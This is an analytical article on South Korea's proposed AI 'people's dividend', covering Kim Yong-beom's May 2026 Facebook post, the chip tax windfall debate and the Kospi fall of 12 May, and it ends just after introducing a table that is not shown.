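# South Korea's proposed AI "people's dividend"

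## Background: the people, the companies and the terms

The "people's dividend" (in Korean, *gukmin baedang*) is a proposal to return part of South Korea's gains from the artificial intelligence boom to all its citizens. Kim Yong-beom, then chief policy aide to President Lee Jae Myung, proposed it in a long Facebook post on the night of 11 May 2026. Share prices in Seoul dropped sharply the next day, and people argued over whether Kim wanted to take profits from chip companies or only to plan for the taxes they would pay anyway. As of early December 2026, the government has paid no dividend, but parliament has approved a state fund for part of the tax money, and the leader of the ruling party has suggested a cash payment to everyone.

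English-language newspapers also write "national dividend" or "citizen dividend" for the same Korean phrase.

### Kim Yong-beom and the policy office

Kim rose through the economic ministries and served as first vice minister of finance before becoming Lee's chief of staff for policy in June 2025, when the new government took office. South Korea's presidential office, which the press calls the Blue House or Cheong Wa Dae, has this post in addition to a chief of staff who runs the whole office. The chief of staff for policy coordinates economic and social policy across the government and designs the president's main projects, according to 문 (2026), in *김용범 靑 정책실장 사퇴…李, 하루 만에 사표 수리*. The holder has no ministry, and a new tax or payment needs a vote in the National Assembly, so nothing Kim wrote on Facebook was binding. Kim's posts carried weight because they came from the aide who planned economic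 policy with the president.

Kim is no longer policy chief. Kim tendered a resignation on 31 August and Lee accepted it on 1 September, according to Hankyoreh's *Blue House policy chief resigns* (2026). By then the May post was a smaller source of pressure on Kim than housing policy and single-stock leveraged exchange-traded funds, which multiply the daily gain or loss of one company's share. Opposition parties were angry about both. Yi (2026), in *President appoints economic growth secretary as new policy chief*, also cites "other controversial economic policies", which could include the May post, though Yi does not name it. The presidential office denied that it had dismissed Kim. An official told reporters that aides there usually last between 14 and 18 months, according to 김 (2026) in *“이제는 자리를 비울 때”…김용범 靑정책실장, 사퇴한 날 남긴 글*, and Kim had lasted about 15. Ha Joon-kyung, an economist who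 was previously Lee's senior secretary for economic growth, has been policy chief since 1 October.

Searches for later news may also return results about another Kim Yong-beom, the vice chairman of Meritz Financial Group. He agreed in November to head a committee on capital-market reform, 윤 (2026) reported in *자본시장 개혁기구 출범⋯초대 위원장에 김용범 부회장*.

### Why people read the Facebook posts as policy

Kim posted often and at length. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Was Kim Yongbeom’s “AI National Dividend” the Cause of the KOSPI Plunge?*, the posts had become a way to learn what Lee's closest aides were thinking before any official announcement. In an earlier essay, on the stock market's climb past 7,500 points, Kim had argued that growth statistics and tax forecasts could not keep up with the chip boom and needed an overhaul. In his 11 May post, he asked what the country should do with the extra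 tax revenue. Regular readers had some reason to treat that post as a preview of an official announcement.

On 12 May an official in the presidential office called the post Kim's personal opinion and said it had nothing to do with any internal review. That may well have been true, in the sense that no draft policy existed. But on 8 June, at a press conference marking his first year in office, Lee promised a plan for using the excess tax revenue from chips. A photograph of the broadcast appears in *반도체산업, 위기에서 슈퍼사이클로* (2026), the July issue of a monthly magazine from the Korea Development Institute (KDI), a state think tank. On 24 June Kim told the Kwanhun Club, a journalists' society, that the extra money should pay for bold youth programmes in the 2027 budget (김 and 신, 2026, *김용범 "초과세수로 담대한 청년 프로그램 만들 것…대규모 성과급, 제도적 기준 필요"*). His May post had already listed start-up money for young people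 as a possible use.

None of this proves that Lee had approved the post, since a government with a large, unplanned rise in tax receipts has to decide what to do with the money whatever an aide writes on Facebook. Still, investors could reasonably take the post as a clue to the government's thinking. Kim kept posting essays after the row. On 21 July he posted one on the state's role in opening up markets for AI, and NewsTomato's *김용범 "AI 시대, 국가 역할은 시장 여는 것"* (2026) covered it as a statement from the policy chief.

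### The government and the opposition

Lee won a snap presidential election in June 2025 as the candidate of the centre-left Democratic Party, which holds a majority in the single-chamber National Assembly. The main opposition is the conservative People Power Party, led by Jang Dong-hyuk. Lee has argued for some time that AI may raise productivity and company profits while widening gaps in jobs and incomes, so the country needs institutions to spread the gains. The slogan for this is an "AI basic society". Kim's idea fitted it closely, which made it harder to believe the claim that the idea was a "personal opinion".

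Local elections were three weeks away, and The Asia Business Daily reported that one ruling-party official had warned that people could take a single word from a presidential aide as a policy signal so close to an election. In October, Lee's chief of staff, Kang Hoon-sik, offered to resign amid falling approval ratings and a dispute over two cabinet nominees, according to The Korea Times' *President Lee names National Tax Service head as new chief of staff* (2026). Lee gave the post to the head of the tax service.

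Both parties backed the deal in December that set up the Future Fund, a state fund for tax revenue from the chip boom. The People Power Party does not oppose all use of the money, but it has attacked the language of "excess profits" and, later, the idea of handing out cash.

### Samsung Electronics, SK hynix and the demand for memory

Samsung Electronics makes phones, televisions and home appliances as well as chips, while SK hynix makes little besides memory chips. The boom at both companies is in memory chips, which come in two main kinds. DRAM holds the data a processor is using, and NAND flash keeps data even when the power is off.

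An AI data centre needs a great deal of both, especially DRAM. A large language model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters, which have to be held in memory. The processor reads them repeatedly as it produces an answer. It can calculate much faster than ordinary memory can deliver the numbers, so an expensive processor is idle part of the time. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) reduces this delay by stacking DRAM chips on top of one another, which allows far more data to move at once. The system also has to store a record of the text it has already processed in each conversation. That record grows with the length of the conversation, and grows further when several AI agents work on one task.

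SK hynix supplied 59% of the world's HBM in 2025 and Samsung 20%, according to figures from the market researcher TrendForce reprinted in KDI's magazine. Memory has averaged about 24% of the world chip market over the past fifty years. Lee Seung-woo, head of research at the brokerage Eugene Investment & Securities, wrote in the same issue that memory's share should come close to half in 2026.

Lee Seung-woo also raised the question of whether the memory boom will last, and much of the case for a people's dividend depends on the answer. Memory has always been a boom-and-bust business, in which high prices lead to new factories, then a glut, and then a price collapse. Lee Seung-woo suspects that the current shortage is not entirely part of this cycle, because more memory now makes an AI system more capable, whereas computer makers used to treat memory as a cost to keep down. But Lee Seung-woo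 still expects overinvestment and falling prices from time to time. The state can promise people something every year if the boom lasts, but if this is an ordinary upswing, the promise would come due just as the money ran out.

Samsung and SK hynix are so large that their performance matters to South Korea as a whole, not only to their shareholders. The country exported $173.4 billion of semiconductors in 2025, 24.4% of all its exports. In mid-June 2026 each company had a market value of more than 2,000 trillion won, and the Kospi, South Korea's main stock index, had passed 9,000. In late 2025 the whole market was worth a little over 0.8 trillion won per index point. At that ratio, an index of 9,000 corresponds to about 7,400 trillion won. By this estimate, the two companies made up roughly half of the market. Because the index weights companies by market value, a 10% fall in both shares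 would lower the Kospi by about 5% if nothing else moved.

### Profit, revenue and tax: four terms

Much of the dispute since May involves four terms that are easy to confuse. An invented country with one chip company and a flat 25% tax on profits can illustrate the differences. In a normal year the company makes a profit of 100. In the boom year it makes 300 and pays 75 in tax. The government had budgeted for a profit of 220, and so 55 in tax. If tax receipts had followed their long-term trend, they would have been 30.

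| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Excess profit | Company profit far above what is normal for the firm or industry | 300 − 100 = 200 |
| Excess tax revenue | Tax receipts above the government's official forecast for the year | 75 − 55 = 20 |
| Windfall revenue | Tax receipts above their long-term trend, even if the government forecast them correctly | 75 − 30 = 45 |
| Windfall tax | A new or higher tax that falls only on unusually high profits | A 20% surcharge on profit above 100 would raise 40 |

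The company pays 75 in tax whether the government spends the money, saves it or distributes it to citizens. Only the windfall tax changes that amount, raising it to 115 and leaving shareholders 40 poorer. Kim said after the share-price fall that the proposal concerned excess tax revenue and was not a call for a windfall tax. A critic can reply that a government used to paying dividends may look for new taxes when receipts fall, but that is a different objection, based on a prediction about later governments.

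Excess profit is the vaguest of the four because no Korean law or ministry has defined the upper limit of normal profit. If normal profit in the example were 150, excess profit would fall from 200 to 150.

The distinction between excess tax revenue and windfall revenue became important only in the autumn, when the government had to say what would go into the Future Fund. According to the Korea Herald's *Future Fund expected to set sail with more than W200tr* (2026), the budget ministry said that windfall revenue comes from structural change or a large swing in the economy, such as an industrial supercycle, while excess tax revenue comes from short-term surprises and forecasting errors. The same money can be both. In the example, the 20 that the government failed to foresee is part of the 45 above trend. But if the government notices the boom in the spring and raises its forecast from 55 to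 75, the excess tax revenue disappears, while the company pays the same amount and the windfall revenue is still 45. Something like this happened in March 2026, when the real government raised its forecast of the year's national tax receipts from 390.2 to 415.4 trillion won, so the additional 25.2 trillion won no longer counted as a surprise.

The law also restricts what a government may do with excess tax revenue, as Oh Jong-hyun of the Korea Institute of Public Finance explained in KDI's magazine. During the year, the government can spend it only through a supplementary budget, a change to the year's budget that needs a separate vote of the National Assembly. The law permits one on grounds such as war, a major disaster, a recession or mass unemployment, but not because tax revenue is high. If money is left after the year closes, the government first pays what it owes to local governments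 and schools. At least 30% of the remainder then goes to a fund for repaying public bailout money, and at least 30% of what is left after that goes towards the national debt. At most 49% of the money remaining after the payments to local governments and schools is therefore free for other uses. These rules would soon have constrained Kim's idea of deciding the principles in advance, and a permanent scheme would probably need a new law.

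Two more terms recur in the debate, and Kim's post touched on both. A basic income is a regular cash payment to every member of a group, with no means test or work requirement. A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned investment fund, which governments usually build up from resource revenue or budget surpluses.

### Dates and exchange rates

On 30 November, nearly three months after Kim Yong-beom had left, the Democratic Party leader Kim Min-seok revived the phrase "people's dividend". He said that with real incomes falling and domestic demand weak, it was time to consider using excess tax revenue for a people's dividend or a "K-Bonus". 이데일리's *또 김용범 국민배당금?* (2026) compared the idea to Kim Yong-beom's in its headline. A week later, *Chip boom, shrinking incomes* (Kim, 2026) in the Korea Times described the Democratic Party's policy chief as open to paying for it through a supplementary budget,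 and the People Power Party as opposed.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 May | Kim Yong-beom proposes a people's dividend on Facebook |
| 12 May | The Kospi falls by as much as 5.1% during the day; the presidential office calls the post a personal opinion |
| 8 June | Lee promises a plan for using excess tax revenue from the chip boom |
| 24 June | Kim tells the Kwanhun Club that extra revenue should fund youth programmes in the 2027 budget |
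| 1 September | Lee accepts Kim's resignation |
| September | The government proposes 162.3 trillion won for the Future Fund |
| 1 October | Ha Joon-kyung becomes policy chief |
| 30 November | Kim Min-seok floats the K-Bonus |
| 2 December | The National Assembly passes the 2027 budget, with a larger Future Fund of about 201.5 trillion won |

The won moved a good deal against the dollar in 2026, so the dollar value of these sums depends on the date. For example, 200 trillion won is about $151 billion at 1,322 won to the dollar but $135 billion at 1,480. The Korea Herald's conversions in early December imply a rate between about 1,320 and 1,350, and in those few days the newspaper gave the same budget of 825 trillion won as both $621.4 billion and $610 billion. Conversions need to use the rate on the day the sum was named, and comparisons between May and December are safer in won.

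## Kim's Facebook post of 11 May 2026

Kim called the post "A Country at a Different Level: Korea's Long-Term Strategy for the AI Era" and published it around midnight, so some newspapers date it 12 May. It is a long essay about the kind of economy South Korea might become, and the people's dividend takes up only part of it. Kim also wanted the state to guarantee everyone one chance in life to start a business, to treat the arts as a strategic industry because AI will take over routine production, and to recruit both chip engineers and care workers from abroad.

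The English translations differ in ways that affected how people read the post. Kim's sentence about who gains from the boom refers to "excess profits" in Asia Business Daily's *Kim Yongbeom: "We Must Discuss the Principle of a National Dividend"* (2026) and to "windfall profits" in Financial News' *Kim Yong-beom: "Let's distribute AI windfall gains to the public"* (2026). English readers who see "windfall" may well think of a windfall tax, which was not in the post.

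### The argument step by step

Kim's reasoning runs roughly as follows.

1. AI is not only a software industry. It is a new kind of industrial infrastructure, and South Korea makes much of the hardware for it.
2. Demand for memory accumulates. Companies first bought chips for data centres that train AI models. They now also need chips for inference, which means running the finished models for users, and Kim expected AI agents, state-backed national AI systems and robots to add to this. Each use needs a lot of memory, and the new uses come on top of the old ones.
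3. Few companies can supply the memory. The technology is hard to master, governments treat the supply as a matter of national security, and customers have to keep upgrading.
4. South Korea may therefore earn excess profits for many years, and become what Kim called a "technology monopoly economy".
5. Such profits concentrate. Shareholders of the memory companies, key engineers and people who own assets in and around Seoul gain most. Much of the middle class may get only a stronger won, limited help from the state and a modest rise in the value of what it owns.
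6. The companies did not produce these gains alone, because they relied on an industrial base that the whole nation built over half a century.
7. Part of the gains should therefore go back "structurally" to all citizens.

Kim also compared South Korea with its rivals. The United States leads in chip design and platforms but has a limited manufacturing base. China manufactures on a huge scale, but many countries do not trust it as a supplier. South Korea makes memory, batteries, displays and power equipment in one country, which gives it "geopolitical leverage", as translated in AsiaNews' *Govt policy chief calls for AI profit sharing*. That may help the country keep its customers, but it does not guarantee that they will continue to pay today's prices.

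The claims about memory demand and scarce suppliers are forecasts, and even if they are right, they do not show that anyone should share the profits. Kim gave three other reasons for sharing them: the boom will widen inequality, the public helped to build the industry, and a society under strain from AI needs money to hold it together. The last gets less attention than the others. Kim wrote that using part of the excess profits to support social stability and ease the transition was "part of the cost of maintaining the system", according to Bloomingbit's *Lee Says Kim's AI Dividend Proposal Was About Extra Tax Revenue*. Each reason could hold without the others, and the first two could hold even if the forecasts are wrong, since a two-year boom can still widen inequality and the public may have helped to build an industry that earns ordinary profits.

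Kim seems to have used "structurally" to mean under a standing rule, settled before the money arrives. The post criticized how the government handled the chip boom of 2021 and 2022, when it spent its excess tax revenue case by case, with no principles agreed beforehand. Kim thought the current boom could be far larger and that spending its proceeds in the same way would waste a rare chance. The post cited Norway, which put its oil revenue into a state fund in the 1990s, as a good example.

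### What Kim wanted to do with the money

Kim listed five possible uses for the money, without choosing among them or proposing a cash payment: start-up capital for young people, a basic income for farming and fishing communities, support for artists, higher pensions, and education accounts for people who need new skills. None of these would reach everyone. A 45-year-old office worker in Seoul, for example, might qualify only for the education account. "All citizens" can therefore only describe the programmes taken together, or some general payment that Kim had not yet designed.

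Some of the programmes would also be easier to cut than others if tax receipts fell. The government can give start-up capital to one year's applicants and none to the next year's, but it can hardly raise a pension for two years and then cut it, because people will have planned their retirement around the higher amount.

Kim named paying down the national debt and building up a sovereign wealth fund as alternatives that cope better with uneven receipts. The government can put whatever sum is available in a given year towards the debt, which lowers interest costs in every later year. A fund can pay out investment returns after the boom has ended. On 8 June, President Lee said that some people thought debt repayment was the best use of the excess tax revenue, but he called it foolish, according to Insight's *李, 초과세수 활용 방안 관련* (2026). By law, however, part of any year-end surplus goes towards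 the debt.

Kim made the whole proposal conditional on excess tax revenue, writing that without it the people's dividend is "a hollow idea" (other translators chose "fantasy" and "pipe dream"). This condition limits the risk to the budget, since the scheme would pay out only when receipts beat the forecast. It also rules out most of what people normally expect from a pension or a basic income.

### Which sentences concern profits and which concern tax

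Kim's post alternated between company profits and tax revenue, which led to the dispute over the following days. The table groups the main statements by the money they refer to.

| Kim's statement | Money it refers to |
|---|---|
| South Korea could for the first time earn sustained excess profits | Company profits |
| Excess profits in the AI era are by nature concentrated | Company profits |
| Using part of the excess profits for social stability is a cost of maintaining the system | Company profits |
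| Part of the "fruits" of the AI infrastructure era should go back to all citizens | Unclear |
| If the boom leads to record excess tax revenue, the country has to design a use for it | Tax revenue |
| The government spent the excess tax revenue of 2021 and 2022 without a plan | Tax revenue |
| South Korea faces Norway's question of how to institutionalise structural excess profits | Company profits |
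| Without excess tax revenue the dividend is a hollow idea | Tax revenue |
| Letting excess profits drain away without a principle could be the more irresponsible choice | Company profits |

The post is consistent if Kim meant that companies earn excess profits, the government collects more tax from them, and citizens get part of that tax. On this reading, he mentioned profits to explain where the wealth comes from and tax to explain how to pay for the dividend. His sentence about record excess tax revenue connects the two. His sentence about the hollow idea makes little sense on any other reading, because a government that meant to take profits directly would not have to wait for a tax surplus.

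But the statement about social stability is harder to read as a proposal about tax revenue, because in it Kim wrote of spending part of the excess profits themselves and did not mention tax. The post's central sentence, about returning the "fruits", mentions neither profits nor tax, so a reader who saw only that sentence in a headline had to guess which Kim meant. Kim said afterwards that the post concerned tax revenue, but Kim Gyuseong (2026), in *'Distribution at All Costs' Has No Future*, a Financial News column of 13 May, argued that the post's core logic was still the social sharing of corporate profit. That is a fair description of the post's moral argument, but not of how the dividend would be funded.

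### The earlier post on the Kospi and tax forecasts

Kim's essay on the Kospi's rise past 7,500 points appeared on 8 May, three days before the dividend post. In it, Kim complained that budget planning starts from economic growth forecasts, which miss much of the chip boom, according to Financial News' *Kim Yong-beom: Semiconductor Boom Could Bring Record Tax Windfall* (2026).

The difficulty comes from the difference between real and nominal gross domestic product (GDP). Real GDP excludes price changes, so it roughly measures how much a country produces. Nominal GDP measures the value of that output at current prices. Suppose a company sells 100 chips at 10 each and has costs of 600. It makes a profit of 400 and, at a tax rate of 25%, pays 100 in tax. The next year it sells the same number of chips at 20 each with the same costs, so it makes a profit of 1,400 and pays 350 in tax. Real output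 has not grown, but nominal sales have doubled and tax has risen to three and a half times what it was. A forecaster who works from real growth will miss the increase in tax, and one who works from nominal growth will predict only part of it.

Real GDP grew 1.7% in the first quarter of 2026, but Kim thought this figure understated the jump in chip prices and exports, according to Bloomingbit's *Korea Chip Boom May Be Understated in GDP*. Nominal GDP might grow by more than 10% over the year. If the boom lasted until 2027, Kim expected tax revenue to reach historic levels in both years. Asia Business Daily's *Kim Yongbeom: "KOSPI 7,500 Can't Be Explained by Old Metrics"* (2026) reports that Kim called the revised economic outlook in the second half of 2026 the "first inflection point" because it would set the direction of the 2027 revenue forecast and budget.

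On 8 May Kim wrote about how much money might come in, and on 11 May about what to do with it. Financial News' *Kim Yong-beom Calls for Sharing AI Gains Through a Universal Citizen Dividend* (2026) called the dividend post a follow-up to the earlier one, which seems right. But the two posts are in tension, because Kim argued that the economy had changed permanently and then tied the dividend to excess tax revenue, which exists only while forecasters underestimate that change. If they take Kim's advice and learn to predict the chip boom, most of the excess disappears. The more lasting the boom, the sooner they will come to expect it.

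The argument would have worked better with windfall revenue, which the government chose in the autumn as the base for most of the Future Fund. Even that base shrinks as the long-term trend catches up with the boom. A fixed share of the tax that chip companies pay would avoid this problem, but it would commit the government to payments in ordinary years too.

### Is the boom structural or another memory cycle?

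Park Su-young, a People Power Party lawmaker on the finance committee, criticized the forecast on Facebook, writing that the chip industry is cyclical and nobody knows when the present boom will end. He also asked what money companies would have left to invest if they gave their operating profits to unions and the public. His objection about investment applies only to a scheme that takes profits, but his objection about cycles also applies to one that spends tax already due.

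There was good evidence in May that the boom was large. On 21 May, Goldman Sachs' *Korea's Stock Market Is Forecast to Set Fresh Highs* (2026) described record shortages of memory chips and put South Korean companies' earnings growth in 2026 at 300%. The bank called this a "supercycle", but a supercycle can still end, and whether the boom will last is the question that matters for Kim's argument.

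Ordinary memory cycles also begin with a shortage. Kim's answer was that each new use now adds to the demand from earlier ones. But growing demand does not keep prices high if supply grows faster. Suppose customers want 100 units of memory and factories can make only 90, so prices are high. Demand then grows 20% a year and reaches 144 after two years. Supply grows only 10% in the first year, to 99, while companies are still building new factories. In the second year those factories open and supply grows 50%, to about 149. Supply now exceeds demand, so prices fall even though demand grew 20% each year.

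The small number of suppliers might prevent overbuilding, since a few companies can more easily hold back, but that has not been enough in the past. The memory industry was just as concentrated when the boom of 2021 and 2022, Kim's own example, gave way in 2023 to heavy losses on chips at both Samsung and SK hynix. The brokerage analyst Lee Seung-woo's view that AI has changed the cycle without ending it seems more careful. High prices and record profits are not enough to distinguish a permanent change from a long upswing, because the two look alike until the new factories open.

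Kim was less certain than the phrase "technology monopoly economy" suggests. The forecast was conditional at several points, and Kim ended the post by warning that wrong choices could turn South Korea back into an ordinary cyclical exporter. It is not obvious how the government's use of tax revenue could do that. Foreign companies' spending on data centres and the construction of new memory factories surely affect chip prices more than anything in the South Korean budget.

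In June Kim called the boom real but "unfamiliar", according to Asia Business Daily's *Kim Yongbeom Raises 'Real Estate Taxation + Alpha'*. The good figures came from chips and AI, not the economy as a whole. Kim pointed to the GDP deflator, which tracks the prices of everything the country produces, including exports. It had risen by more than 10%, while consumer prices had risen by 3% to 4%. South Korea was getting much higher prices for its exports, which alone did nothing for shopkeepers or builders. This supports Kim's claim that the gains concentrate, but it weakens the claim that they will last, since an economy that depends on one product's price is more exposed when that price falls.

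### The "half-century foundation"

The post's moral case rests mostly on its statement that the whole nation built the industrial base over half a century. Few people would deny that the public contributed, but whether this gives citizens a claim beyond ordinary tax depends on what they contributed.

Schools, roads and the power grid served every company in the country. A chip maker may have used them more than a restaurant did, but corporate tax already partly accounts for that because it rises with profit. Anyone arguing that citizens deserve more would have to show that the normal rate charges the company too little for what it received.

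Public credit is a better basis for a claim, because a lender or investor who takes a risk normally expects something in return. In 2001 and 2002 creditor banks, several of them state-owned, rescued the failing memory maker Hynix, now SK hynix, by lending it more money and turning debt into shares. Without the rescue, the company might have far less profit today. But the banks later sold their shares, so they have already had their return, and it would be odd to charge the present shareholders a second time.

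State aid to the chip industry comes closest to supporting Kim's claim. Under the Semiconductor Special Act, the state helps pay for factories, research, training and infrastructure, and a committee under the president draws up a plan every five years. The special account for this aid holds about 2 trillion won, according to KDI's magazine. In March, the forecast for 2026 tax revenue rose by 25.2 trillion won, more than twelve times that amount, though not all of the increase came from chips. A taxpayer who regards the aid as an investment could conclude that it has already earned a large return through ordinary taxes. However, the account does not include the tax credits that companies receive for investing in new plant.

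These credits came up on 23 July at a forum that a social reform committee under the prime minister held with the country's two union federations. The economist Jung Seung-il argued that chip companies had plenty of money to invest during the boom and did not need the credits, according to iNews24's *오준호 기본소득정책연구소장, 반도체 초과 이익 "국민에게 일부 직접 환원해야"* (2026). Jung wanted to suspend them while the boom lasts and spend the money on suppliers, training and basic science. Oh Jun-ho, who heads a basic income institute, wanted to return part of the excess profits directly to citizens because state support and the public's contribution had helped create them. Cho Yeon-sung, a professor of international trade, started from much the same premise and asked for more research funding, training and help for partner companies.

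As these speakers show, people can agree that the public contributed and still disagree about who should get the money. Farmers made their own claim before Kim wrote about a dividend. On 28 April Moon Geum-joo, a Democratic Party lawmaker, said that farmers and fishermen had sacrificed for the chip boom by accepting foreign competition under free trade agreements, and asked for a share of the benefits for rural communities. If contribution or sacrifice creates the claim, a rice farmer who lost income to imports should get more than a Seoul lawyer who bought cheaper food. Kim's conclusion that all citizens should get a return needs a further reason. Perhaps the best one is that nobody can work out how much each person contributed to an industrial base built over fifty years, so equal shares are reasonable.

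The premise has continued to appear since Kim left office. On 5 July Kim wrote that companies can make AI but that building power grids, preparing industrial sites and organising supply chains is the state's work, according to iNews24's *김용범 "기업이 AI 만들지만…전력망 만드는 건 국가의 일"* (2026). Insight's *김민석, 반도체 초과세수 국민배당 제안에 비판 쏟아지자 재반박* (2026) reported that Kim Min-seok, the Democratic Party leader, cited the state's role and the people's contribution when critics attacked the K-Bonus in December.

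### The firm and its shareholders

Lee Byung-tae, an honorary professor at the technology university KAIST and vice chairman of a presidential committee on regulation, rejected the idea that the nation has any such claim. His criticism therefore came from inside the administration's circle. He argued that the people's dividend was the product of a feudal view of the firm and infringed the market and the rights of shareholders, according to Newspim's *이병태 "국민배당은 봉건적 기업관 산물…시장·주주권 침해"* (2026). The comparison is presumably with a lord who had a standing right to part of his tenants' harvest because they grew it on his land. In a market economy the state has no such right. It sets taxes by law, companies pay them, and the rest belongs to the shareholders, who also bear the losses when memory prices collapse.

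Lee Byung-tae also argued that the government, which was pressing companies to improve their governance in the name of shareholders' rights, could hardly be acting consistently if it also decided how companies should use their profits for public policy. Calling some profits "excess" requires a standard for normal profits, and Han Dong-hoon, a former leader of the People Power Party, thought it dangerous to let the state set one.

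The Democratic Party lawmaker Ahn Do-geol replied that the critics had changed the subject. Kim's proposal concerned only the use of a large surplus in corporate tax, Ahn wrote on Facebook, and would not force companies to share their profits. It meant agreeing on principles before spending the money, The Asia Business Daily reported. If that is all it meant, Lee Byung-tae's objection about property fails, because shareholders have no right to decide how the government spends tax that is already owed. Han's standard for normal profits also becomes unnecessary, since the government only has to compare its receipts with its forecast.

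Ahn's reply weakens Kim's argument, though. A government may spend its tax revenue on whatever parliament approves, without first proving that the nation built the chip industry. If only tax already due is at issue, the half-century claim adds very little, and the dividend has to be weighed against hospitals, defence and debt repayment by how much good each would do. But if the nation's contribution entitles citizens to part of the gains, it is hard to see why the entitlement should stop at whatever the present tax rate yields.

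Jung Seung-il's plan for the tax credits illustrates the difficulty. Suppose a company's tax is 75 before credits, and a credit for its new factory reduces this to 60. Suspending the credit would raise its bill by 15, at the shareholders' expense. Jung could defend the increase with Kim's premise about public support, without anyone having to call it a windfall tax. Ahn's assurance would not cover the increase, because the company does not already owe the extra 15.

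## The share-price fall of 12 May 2026

Kim's Facebook post went up about nine hours before the Seoul stock market opened on Tuesday 12 May. Share prices had been climbing steeply. Financial News reported that the Kospi had gained 4.32% on Monday to close at 7,822.24, with Samsung Electronics up 6.33% and SK hynix up 11.51%.

### The trading day

| Time in Seoul | Kospi | Change from Monday's close |
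|---|---|---|
| 9:00 a.m., opening | 7,953.41 | +1.68% |
| Early high | 7,999.67 | +2.27% |
| 9:55 a.m. | 7,922.08 | +1.28% |
| Low, between 10 a.m. and 1:30 p.m. | 7,421.71 | −5.12% |
| 1:30 p.m. | 7,632.12 | −2.43% |
| 3:30 p.m., close | 7,643.15 | −2.29% |

The index came within 0.33 points of 8,000, began to fall at about 10 a.m. and dropped 578 points, or 7.2%, from its high to its low. Both chip companies had set records that morning. Samsung reached 291,500 won and closed at 279,000, down 2.28% on the day. SK hynix reached 1,967,000 won and closed at 1,835,000, down 2.39%.

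Foreign investors sold 5.62 trillion won more in shares than they bought, according to the closing note from the brokerage KB Securities. SK hynix accounted for 3.11 trillion of this and Samsung's ordinary shares for 2.20 trillion. Foreigners were net sellers for the fourth trading day in a row, and their net sales over the four days reached about 20 trillion won. South Korean individuals bought most of the shares that foreigners sold. The won weakened by 14.2 to end at 1,489.2 per dollar, DigitalToday reported.

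### The case for blaming the post

According to Bloomberg Tax's *Korea Roils Market by Floating ‘Citizen Dividend’ From AI* (2026), Kim's post "fueled sharp swings" in share prices as investors tried to work out what it meant, and the index recovered some of its losses after Kim explained that the money would come from excess tax revenue. Minseung Kang wrote in *Bloomberg Says Kospi Whipsawed by ‘AI Citizen Dividend’ Remarks*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting, that some investors had expected an extra tax on chip companies' profits. Oninvest's *Seoul has proposed sharing AI earnings with citizens* reports that the Financial Times also linked the fall to the post.

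This account fits several facts. Foreign investors did most of the selling, and they sold mainly the two companies whose profits the post was about. Both companies' shares turned from gains to losses when the index did.

The recovery is weaker evidence. The Kospi regained only 221 of the 578 points it had lost, about 38%. If fear of a new tax had caused the whole fall, and investors had believed Kim's explanation, the index should have regained much more. Investors may have only half believed him. But Financial News' *KOSPI Composite Index closes at 7,643.15* (2026) quotes a simpler explanation from Kang Jin-hyuk, an analyst at Shinhan Investment & Securities, who said buyers came in because they thought the drop had gone too far. Share prices often recover part of a sudden fall without official reassurance.

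### When foreign investors learned of the post

The opening price casts doubt on Bloomberg's account. Korean readers could have seen the post overnight, yet the market opened higher and both chip companies rose to records. The Asia Business Daily concluded from this that the causal link was uncertain. Another article in the same newspaper, *KOSPI Plunges... Foreign Media Cite Yongbum Kim's AI National Dividend Proposal*, wrongly places the 10 a.m. plunge "immediately after" the post, which had appeared about ten hours earlier.

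One could reasonably reply that foreign fund managers do not read Kim's Facebook page and reacted when the news reached them in English. This argument depends on the first English-language headline having appeared shortly before 10 a.m., but the time of that headline is not established. Bloomberg Tax's version is a second update, stamped 4:16 p.m. UTC, which was 1:16 a.m. on Wednesday in Seoul. razomua.media's *Facebook Post Crashed South Korean Kospi by 5%* says that the news began to spread at around 10 a.m., but it is a poor guide to the morning's timing because it gives the Kospi's high for the day, 7,999, as its opening level.

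The presidential office complained to Bloomberg about its coverage of the proposal. Bloomberg's first headline was "South Korea Proposes National Dividend Using AI Profits", and it connected the story to falling share prices only afterwards, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Blue House Protests Bloomberg's "Distorted Reporting on AI National Dividend"*. Because the first headline does not mention the market, it may well date from before the plunge or from its first minutes, but it could also be a little later.

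The office sent its letter on 14 May and blamed Bloomberg's "inaccurate framing", which Bloomberg later corrected, for confusing the market and hurting investor sentiment. Financial News' *It Makes No Sense That Semiconductor Dividends Would Send KOSPI Tumbling* (2026) reported that on the same day the Democratic Party's chief spokesperson, Kang Jun-hyun, rejected the claim that Kim's remarks had sunk share prices. The two positions are compatible only if the coverage moved the market and the post did not. In that case, the government was accepting much of Bloomberg's account of why investors sold.

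The figures on foreign selling make it less likely that a headline set off the fall. Foreigners had already sold a net 2.00 trillion won of shares by 9:55 a.m., according to Financial News' *KOSPI Holds in the 7,900 Range Ahead of 8,000* (2026). That was more than a third of the day's total, sold in the first 55 minutes while the index was still up. They sold another 3.6 trillion over the remaining five and a half hours, at less than a third of the earlier pace. The first hour is usually busy, and there could have been a burst of selling just after 10 a.m. that these averages don't show. Still, foreigners did not need an English headline to start selling. South Korean institutions changed direction more clearly. They had bought a net 0.50 trillion won by 9:55 but ended the day as net sellers of 1.21 trillion.

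### Other possible causes

KB Securities, which did not mention Kim, attributed the day's fall to investors taking profits just below 8,000, a report that President Trump was considering a return to war with Iran, and caution before the release of US inflation figures.

Investors had large profits to take after the rally. Between the start of May and 11 May, the Kospi had risen 18.54%, Samsung 29.48% and SK hynix 46.19%, according to Korea Economic Daily's *Kospi Falls 2.3% to 7,643 After Nearly Touching 8,000*. Only two of 26 industries, chips and cars, had beaten the index. The May rise had taken five trading days, and Han Ji-young, an analyst at Kiwoom Securities, warned that its speed was becoming a burden. Financial News quoted this warning in its report on prices at 9:55, before the plunge, so it deserves more weight than explanations given after the close.

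According to investingLive (2026), CNN reported that Trump had grown impatient with the Iran talks and was considering major combat operations more seriously than in recent weeks. The Indian newspaper Lokmat Times had published the report online by 11:50 a.m. Seoul time, in *Trump weighs renewed military action against Iran* (2026). That does not show whether traders had seen the news by 10 a.m., so the Iran explanation has the same gap in its timing as the one based on Kim's post.

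Samsung was also in a labour dispute. Talks over bonuses had run for 11 hours on Monday without agreement and resumed on Tuesday, and an 18-day strike was due to begin on 21 May, according to Tom's Hardware's *South Korean official proposes 'citizen dividend' payouts from AI windfall*. A strike would hurt Samsung far more than SK hynix, and might even help SK hynix by making memory scarcer, but SK hynix's shares fell twice as much as Samsung's after 9:55.

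The table shows how much each share or sector had changed from Monday's close by 9:55 a.m. and by the end of trading. The last column shows how far each fell between those two times.

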